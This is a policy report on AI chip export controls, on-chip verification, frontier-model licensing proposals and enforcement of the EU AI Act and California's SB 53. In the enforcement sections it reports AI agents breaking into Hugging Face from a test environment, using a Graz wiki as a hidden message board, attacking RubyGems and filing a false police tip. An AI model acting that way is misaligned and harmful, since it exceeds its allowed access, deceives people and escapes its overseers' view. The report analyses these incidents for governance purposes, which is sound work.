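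Exporters also need a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports another exemption, for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. That exemption will be hard to police, because chips used to recommend videos can also train language models.

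Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Some seem to be acting before the deadline. Asian data centres were sounding out American customers to replace Chinese ones in November, according to headlines in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October. The price drop is consistent with Chinese demand leaving the market, though it could have other causes.

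### The defence bill

Congress may soon put stricter controls into law. In July, lawmakers moved to add three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

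By 8 December the House defense bill contained all three acts. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days, with support from both parties. 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reports that the new limits on chipmaking equipment would not apply to foreign manufacturers' existing factories in China, including those of Samsung and SK.

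The Chip Security Act matters most for verification. The version that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them. Commerce could choose from options including location checks and "periodic" audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that audits should be random or at very short notice, like nuclear inspections, because an owner who expects inspectors can move the chips first.

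### Have the controls slowed China?

Estimates of how many chips reached China despite the rules are very rough. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* gives a headline figure of more than $7 billion for Nvidia chip sales to China. It connects those sales to ties between Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. The dollar figure does not show how many chips were sold in violation of the rules, since some sales to China were legal.

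Ownership data suggest that China is still short of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that attribute about 1.1 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or between 5% and 6%. Chinese companies can use more than that, because they rent chips abroad and some chips in the data have no known owner.

Chinese developers have themselves complained about the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In November 2026, people familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expected to take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it lost all access to overseas computing power.

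Longer gaps between releases would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model started no further behind. Suppose a new Moonshot model is four months behind the best closed models at release. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, the lag grows to ten months before the next one and averages seven. If it releases one a year, the lag grows to 16 months and averages ten. However, the forecast is conditional and comes from unnamed sources while the company would like the rule to change.

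A delay at Z.ai is harder to interpret. The company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but fell behind schedule. One source said this was partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation. The chip rule had only just taken effect, but the source thought it could delay the release into 2027. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs like models three or four times as large.

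One reading of this evidence is that the controls are working and would have worked better with fewer gaps. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as suddenly in trouble now that the US government and American AI companies are closing off methods the developers had long relied on. Chinese developers could legally rent the forbidden chips for most of the past four years, so the strong models they produced in that time do not by themselves prove that controls fail.

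By making chips scarce, the controls may have sped up Chinese companies' efforts to use chips more efficiently and to make their own, but they did not start either effort. Beijing had been funding a domestic chip industry since long before 2022. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, well beyond the level at which the controls were meant to hold China. Companies with plenty of chips also look for efficient methods, as Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute shows.

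Both readings can be partly right. The controls have probably left Chinese developers with much less computing power than they would otherwise have bought, while efficiency, distillation and rented chips made up for some of the loss. Nobody knows how much they made up, because nobody can observe what the same companies would have built with unlimited chips. The months after February 2027 will provide a better test if the new rule closes off most renting.

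### Using chips to check what developers do

Export controls deny chips to particular buyers. Governments could also use chips to check whether domestic developers follow other rules, such as requirements to report large training runs. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to practical use. The table shows five that monitor how people use chips.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
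|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now | Each company sees only its own customers |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Usable now with cooperative customers | Untested against customers who disguise their work |
| Monitoring a building's electricity use | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot tell AI from other heavy computing |
| Identity checks on customers | Near-term | Customers can split work between providers |
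| Counting operations on the chip itself | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

One proposal for customer checks would have a cloud company add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at a set fraction of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours at the speed used above, so a warning at 10 million would catch it. But a customer who divided the run among ten providers would use only about 7 million chip-hours at each, too few to trigger a warning unless the providers shared their totals.

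The United States came close to requiring such checks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but the Commerce Department's "know your customer" rules were still only a proposal in December 2024, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since November's rule, suppliers and data centres have had a strong reason to find out where large customers are headquartered, though this is narrower than a general duty to know who is training what.

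The Biden order also required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold and companies to report very large computing clusters. Ansari thinks this showed that governments can run a reporting system. Nobody tested whether the reports were complete or what would happen if a company tried to hide a run.

Software that recognises AI training could help find unreported training runs. In one experiment, it identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 large computing jobs are unreported training runs, and that the software classifies both these runs and the other jobs correctly 95% of the time. It would flag nine or ten of the unreported runs, along with about 50 other jobs. These results would help regulators decide whom to question, but would be too unreliable for automatic penalties.

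### Chips that report on themselves

The most ambitious proposals would build the checking into the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that places each AI chip in a sealed case with a second, smaller processor that sees everything going in and out. The smaller processor uses a secret key to sign statements about how the chip is being used. Statements from many chips could be combined to prove that a developer stayed below a compute limit, without revealing the exact amount used or the model. If someone opens the case, the device erases the key and can no longer sign anything.

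The same processor could enforce rules. For example, it might block the chip if no new software update arrived for three months. An authority could then provide each update only if the chip's owner had followed the rules, so the owner would need continued approval to use it.

A chip's location is easier to verify. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, or 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. Nvidia demonstrated optional location software in 2025.

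Some parts of the larger design exist too. Recent Nvidia chips can encrypt the data they process and already have counters for operations and memory use. But engineers built the counters to find faults, and a determined owner could interfere with them. Another design would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across each chip, which together would take up only about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

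Time is a bigger problem. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A programme that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, though early versions may need to have weaker security and simpler rules. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are also the least developed. Ansari recommends designing chips to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no chip can resist every attack by a state.

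In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose combining such chips with a worldwide register and production limits to create a "pause button" for AI training. They acknowledge that the hardware is unfinished and the political will may be missing.

### Chips already sold and smaller training runs

New safeguards do little about the millions of chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips from the factory, because so few factories exist, and could supervise known data centres. Finding hidden data centres is the hardest part. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of frontier AI chips, though Epoch did not look for smaller sites. Satellites reliably spot facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

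Enforcing these controls gets harder as developers learn to train capable models with less compute. A three-month training run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 chips, and the data center housing them would be visible from space. A run of 10^25 operations needs about 3,200 chips, which might fit in a building that looks like any other warehouse. The same trend weakens export controls, since a smuggled or stockpiled batch of chips can train a better model each year.

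### Who decides which chips may run

Chip companies lose sales when governments restrict exports, and their opposition helped end the AI Diffusion Rule. Rehman notes that the Chip Security Act's deadlines are longer than in a 2025 draft and suspects that lobbying by the Semiconductor Industry Association is the reason, but offers no evidence. Other governments can retaliate. China limited exports of critical minerals to American military users after the December 2024 controls, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

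Renewable authorisation would carry much greater risks, because whoever controlled the updates could disable chips by withholding them. A government could shut down hospitals, banks or a rival country's research, and a company could shut down its competitors. Foreign buyers would have good reason to prefer Chinese chips that could not be disabled this way, even if they were slower, and the controls would become less effective as those buyers left.

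Petrie and colleagues would open the whole design to inspection and let different groups set the rules, from the chip's owner alone to several states voting together. They also suggest guaranteeing some uses so that no later update could forbid them. These safeguards would limit abuse, but each makes the system slower to use in an emergency. Before the chips were made, rival governments would also have to agree on who gets a vote, and they could not easily change this once millions of chips were running.

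## Would requiring a licence give regulators more power?

A chip that runs only with an authority's continued approval would amount to a licence built into hardware. Lawmakers could also require such approval without new hardware. Neither the EU nor any US state requires it for frontier models, but several American proposals come close, and China has a similar requirement for public AI services.

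### Who has to prove what

The mildest requirement is registration, where a developer tells the state who it is and carries on working. The FRONTIER Act, a bill published in July 2026, would create a public federal registry of large frontier developers and make them disclose their owners, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Disclosure rules such as California's also require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and the state can penalise them later if they fail to. A stricter law would let an authority test a finished model and block its release. Full licensing is the strictest option, making training or release illegal until the authority approves it.

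| Arrangement | When the state acts | Who has to prove what | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | When a developer reaches a certain size | The state must prove any later offence | The model comes out |
| Disclosure with later penalties | After a breach or an accident | The state must prove that the developer broke a duty | The model comes out |
| Testing with a power to block | Before release | The state must show that the model is too risky | The model comes out |
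| Full licence | Before training or release | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | The model stays unreleased or untrained |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that, after testing, experts put the chance that a model could seriously help an attacker at 20%. An authority that has to show that danger is more likely than not can't block the model, but a developer that has to show a 95% chance of safety can't release it. The same is true of any model with a risk between 5% and 50%.

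An authority with too few testers keeps safe models off the market if every model needs a licence, and lets dangerous ones through if models can be released unless it blocks them. A law that gives the authority a power to block, but also forbids release until testing ends and sets no deadline for testing, is in effect a licence requirement.

### The proposals of 2023

Anderljung and colleagues (2023) set out much of the case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that penalties come only after a company has broken a rule, whereas aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking require permission first. They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest AI activities, and only when there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They considered a licence potentially excessive for the AI systems of 2023.

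A licence to deploy a model would work much like the approval of a medicine, which a company may develop but not sell until it has been properly tested. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that this would be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release, and developers often use new models internally or let outside workers test them. A licence to develop could therefore require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. There are precedents in the United States, which requires a special certificate for flying experimental aircraft and registers and inspects most holders of certain dangerous pathogens.

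*Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported licensing requirements in testimony to the US Senate. So did Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted guarantees of security before deployment. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences that would depend on a developer's risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. Their proposal would have let regulators audit any company that applied.

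Congress passed none of this, and Washington's main worry later shifted from safety to overregulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Hawley and Blumenthal returned in 2025 with a bill that would make the Energy Department test the most advanced systems. Companies that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day (LegisLetter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). Another bill would have set up a review office in the Commerce Department, with evaluations similar to the government's security reviews of foreign investments (Senator Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*).

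### Blocking a model without a licensing law

In June 2026, the Trump administration showed that it could stop a release without any of these laws, when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls this a "de facto licensing regime". Bullock objects that officials were caught by surprise, relied on powers designed for other purposes, and gave the company no due process, but does not say whether the order was wise.

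Through Executive Order 14409, the White House had also created a voluntary review of new models before their release. In August five Democratic senators complained that federal oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A licensing law would therefore give officials some powers that they have already used without one. It could also require them to publish criteria, meet deadlines and allow appeals, none of which the June order required.

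Senate negotiators considered a law of this kind in September, on terms first reported by Rozen (2026) in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models that it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The draft thus divided the burden of proof, since a company would have to show its precautions when asked and the government would have to defend a block in court if challenged.

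The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests, and they had not published any text (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

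In July, Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) published his proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Risk Board". It provides for testing before public release, and its definition of a frontier model has no compute threshold. The definition covers any model, or system combining several models, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could modify to do so. This would include some agents and efficient models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It could also include an open-weight model whose safeguards users can remove. But a developer might not know whether the law applied until it had tested the finished model.

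Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further. His bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Under a permanent ban, no test result would allow a developer to build superintelligence.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Representative Trahan's office, 2026) would license independent bodies to assess the safety practices of very large developers, but it would not license the models. Bullock explains the advantage of licensing auditors in discussing an earlier House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Illinois law requires audits, but developers choose and pay the auditors, who may compete to cause their customers the least trouble. A federal agency that licensed auditors could set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke an auditor's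 licence. However, the House draft left it unclear whether a developer would have to do anything when an auditor found its precautions inadequate.

### Amodei's plan for a speed limit

Anthropic's Dario Amodei moved towards supporting prior approval of AI models during 2026. In June, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency rules were no longer enough, and proposed a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Independent testers would examine models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only because of those risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

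The November plan, published as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), goes further. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, the government could block training and internal use as well as release, under what Amodei calls "a well-defined administrative process". Power over internal use matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, before any release that an authority could have blocked.

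The plan also includes capability thresholds. A developer could not train or deploy a model above a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. For those models, the burden of proof would presumably fall on the developer, as it does under a licence.

Its newest element is a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successor. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days. As an experiment, Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security research.

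A waiting period delays a company by less than the full length of the wait, because researchers can continue with older models. If a new model would double the speed of research, the work done during a 90-day wait would have taken 45 days with the new model, so the company loses 45 days. If the new model would make research ten times faster, the company loses 81 days. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 7 days in the first case and about 13 in the second. The same legal wait therefore slows developers more as AI takes over more of the research, which is the situation that worries Amodei.

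Outsiders can't see which model a company's researchers are using, so to enforce the wait, an authority would need evaluators with employee-like access. Amodei wants to make such evaluators compulsory too. The authority would also have to define what counts as a "significantly" stronger model, and a developer could try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, said that Democrats will try to regulate AI but that the Trump administration will veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

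### China's filing system

China requires two filings from AI services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. The algorithm filing is close to simple registration. A provider submits details of its algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service. The generative AI filing is much closer to a licence, because in practice a provider needs it before launching to the public.

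For the generative filing, the provider first tests its own service and training data. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, along with its lists of banned keywords and test questions. Officials there review the documents and can try the service before they pass the application to the national office. The national office makes the final decision and publishes the names of successful services.

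The tests mostly concern content. A 2024 technical document, the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and leaks of trade secrets. Providers must check at least 4,000 samples of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. At least 90% of the model's answers to 1,000 test questions must also be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit keeps a provider from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

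Requiring approval has not kept the industry small. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing, an average of about 32 a month since the rules took effect. In September and October the average was about 66 a month. The notices list only services that passed, so they don't show how many failed, withdrew or never applied.

The system gives Beijing considerable control over who may offer a chatbot to the Chinese public and what the chatbot may discuss. Reed Smith notes that providers must also review and limit the models used in their products. Because China blocks foreign websites, a foreign company can't easily serve Chinese users online without filing. The United States and the EU have no comparable barrier.

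The filing does much less to control dangerous capabilities. None of the pass marks measures whether a model can break into a computer network. A company can pass the filing with a well-filtered chatbot and publish the underlying weights for anyone abroad to download and modify. The system also does not cover models that a company uses only internally, which are a main target of Amodei's plan.

### What imperfect tests would do

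Any authority that approves models will sometimes block safe ones and let dangerous ones through. Suppose that 5 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The authority would block 4 dangerous models and about 10 safe ones, and let 1 dangerous model through. Fewer than a third of the blocked models would be dangerous. Just over 1% of the approved models would be dangerous, compared with 5% of all models.

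Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the mistakes cost. If each wrongly blocked model costs its developer $100 million in delays, the ten mistakes cost about $1 billion. To make up for that, catching the four dangerous models would have to prevent an average of $250 million in harm from each. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, the test would still block about ten safe ones, and the potential harm from the dangerous one would have to exceed $1.2 billion. This supports Anderljung and colleagues' view that licensing suits only the riskiest activities. A first filter, such as a compute threshold, would also help.

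Repeated applications would weaken the test. If its errors are random, a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each time, so a developer that resubmitted a blocked model unchanged up to three times would get it approved about half the time. An authority would have to require evidence that a blocked model had really changed before testing it again.

### Would licences protect the largest companies?

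David Sacks, who had dismissed the September call as a bid for regulatory capture, said the same of Amodei's November plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but also distrusts Amodei as its author, because Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Licences add to small companies' usual compliance burden, because an applicant has to pay for tests, lawyers and security before it earns anything from its model.

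Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggest subsidies to reduce compliance costs for smaller developers. Amodei's plan would exempt most start-ups because it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but it would still burden a challenger just as it caught up with the leaders. But a power to block training would hurt the leading company most if its next model failed the test, and Anthropic can't be sure its own models would always pass.

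Whether a licence would give regulators more power depends partly on who writes the tests. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Amodei also prefers a federal minimum that states could exceed, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), so Anthropic is not seeking the uniform national rule that many other AI companies want.

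Licences also give officials power over companies. A developer that needs approval for every new model has good reason not to criticise the government that grants it. Narrow grounds for refusal, published reasons and quick appeals would reduce this danger, but they would make it harder for officials to respond to a risk that lawmakers did not foresee.

### Foreign and open models

A licensing requirement would bind companies that need the country's market or have staff and data centres there. Like other rules on closed models, it would delay wide access to a dangerous capability only until a foreign developer published the weights of a model with the same capability.

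A slow review could reverse the order in which models appear. Suppose a closed American model is ready in January and a foreign developer plans to release an equivalent open model in June. An eight-month review would delay the American model until September, so the open model would come out first, unless its developer needed access to the American model to build it. Defenders would then have no head start with the closed model, although the authority could give them one by letting vetted security teams use the model during the review.

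Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls, limits on remote access to data centres, and better protection against theft and distillation. These measures could make open models lag further behind closed ones and leave more time for testing, but they would not stop a foreign developer that already had enough chips.

### Can officials judge a model?

An authority also needs people who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiqued a framework that OpenAI proposed. It found that most of what the framework needed did not yet exist, including measurement methods, threshold definitions, and institutions to carry out the assessments. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that a lack of expertise would also make regulators easier to capture.

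Medicine offers a partial solution. A drug company pays for its own trials and has to convince the regulator with the results, so the regulator needs enough skill to judge the evidence but not to produce it. A licence for AI models could work the same way. But drug regulators have had decades to settle what counts as a convincing trial, and Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system. An AI licensing process that took a tenth as long, about nine months, would still last longer than many models stay at the frontier.

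The comparison with aircraft has a different weakness. Users can give a model new abilities after it has been tested, by connecting it to new tools or letting it compute for longer, whereas an airline can't give a certified plane new abilities by downloading free software. A licence that covered only the model as tested could therefore be out of date within weeks.

Amodei suggests that the government could authorise private testers and inspect their work. This would add expertise quickly, but the testers would need to be paid in a way that didn't reward leniency. Bullock argues that the federal government can't build the necessary skill in days or months, so it should start before it needs strong powers. The House draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and the authority to write detailed rules.

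That is a reason to start with a power to block models on a few grounds that testers can already measure. The center and its British counterpart both test hacking ability, for example, and can compare a new model with earlier ones. Tests for a risk such as loss of control are less developed, so under a full licence officials would have to either rely on the developer's word or hold back every model they could not assess.

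## Can regulators enforce the rules they already have?

Licensing is only a proposal in the United States, but the EU and California already have laws for frontier developers. To enforce them, officials must learn that a company may have broken a rule, obtain evidence, prove the breach, and impose a remedy that costs the company more than it gained.

### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money obeys a rule if

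chance of penalty × size of penalty > gain from breaking the rule

The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with annual turnover of $50 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion. If it would gain $200 million by skipping legally required safeguards, the fine deters it if the chance of paying the full amount is above about 13% (200 ÷ 1,500).

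California's maximum penalty is much lower, at $1 million per violation (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). If the firm commits one violation and is certain to pay the maximum, its net gain is still $199 million.

| Law | Maximum penalty | What would outweigh a gain of $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover | A chance above 13% of the full fine |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The full penalty for more than 200 violations |
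| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The full penalty for at least 68 violations |

SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, such as whether each day of a continuing breach is a new violation. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million while considering the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. The penalty applies only to large developers, so smaller ones that break the law's reporting rules face no fine under SB 53.

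The chance of a penalty depends on every step of enforcement. Suppose, with invented figures, that an authority has a 50% chance of learning of a breach, then a 60% chance of getting the evidence, a 70% chance of proving its case and a 50% chance of imposing the full fine. The overall chance is 10.5%, too low to deter the firm even under EU law. If better monitoring raised the chance of learning of the breach to 70%, the overall chance would be 14.7%, enough to deter the firm.

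Fines are often far below the legal maximum. In July 2026 the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under the Digital Markets Act (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Christoph (2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*) puts 3% of the turnover of Google's parent company at more than €9 billion, so the fine was less than 0.3% of turnover. For the firm in the example, the same share of $50 billion would be under $150 million, which it could pay and still profit. Delay also weakens a fine. If the firm expects to pay in five years and can earn 10% a year on its money in the meantime, the full $1.5 billion is worth about $930 million today, and the chance of a fine needed to deter the firm rises to more than 21%.

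Removing a model from the market could cost a firm more than a fine. If the firm earned $10 billion a year in the EU, each month off the market would cost it over $800 million in revenue. But European businesses that depend on the model would also suffer, which gives officials a reason to hesitate.

The calculation also assumes that the company chooses to break the rule. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic wanted its agents to attack anyone in the agent incidents of 2026. But the companies may have saved time and money by not containing and monitoring their agents more tightly, and a penalty can deter a company from making that saving.

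### How regulators learn of a breach

Regulators often depend on the developer to tell them about an incident. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. But Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before going public, as Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In both accounts the information came from OpenAI, and both could be true as far as each speaker knew, since a company that briefs the Commission does not have to brief Parliament.

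Other incidents took longer to come out. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a timeline. On 5 September OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when. The AI Act requires such reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before the public confirmation. On 11 September outside researchers described an attack that OpenAI agents had carried out in May on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages.

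In a smaller incident in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam, but the incident shows that a developer can lose track of what its agents do on other people's systems.

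A legal deadline would not have prevented this delay. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time. New York's 72-hour reporting period will start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That makes it harder for a company to postpone deciding whether an incident has occurred, but the rule still depends on the company looking for incidents.

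A false tip would almost certainly not count as a critical safety incident in either state. Legislators narrowed several of California's categories to cases that cause actual harm, and even the Hugging Face break-in fell outside them. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the incident reports it has reviewed. If the first summary shows few incidents, that may be due more to the narrow definition than to the safety of the models.

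Whistleblowers can reveal what a company does not report. The EU has had a reporting tool for them since November 2025. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it anonymously. The EU also has complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on somebody else's model, but PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that people must identify themselves to use those.

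California bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. But this protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from it. An engineer on another team who notices that nobody reads the agents' logs would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Because the protected group is small, an employer may also find it easier to guess who made a report.

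### The AI Office's first months

Before 2 August 2026, the AI Office could ask companies for information or access to a model but could not compel them to provide it. When EU officials wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos model because of its hacking ability, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI was more forthcoming, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned that once the AI Office had its new powers, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

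Since August the office has been able to demand documents, test models itself or through outside experts, and order a provider to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A regulation on how to run these evaluations and proceedings took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, explained that some providers did not receive requests because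 the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*).

OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that the office judged these insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests by mid-October. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

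By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or ordered any company to withdraw a model. Four months is a short time for such a case. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A company can also be fined up to 3% for refusing to answer a request or giving misleading information. Christoph puts this ceiling at 1%, but Article 101 sets no separate, lower limit for these violations. If it did, a firm that had committed a serious breach might face a smaller fine by withholding the evidence than by handing it over.

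### Checking what companies say

A company's answer to a regulator's request is still its own account. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties rely on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) similarly objects that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

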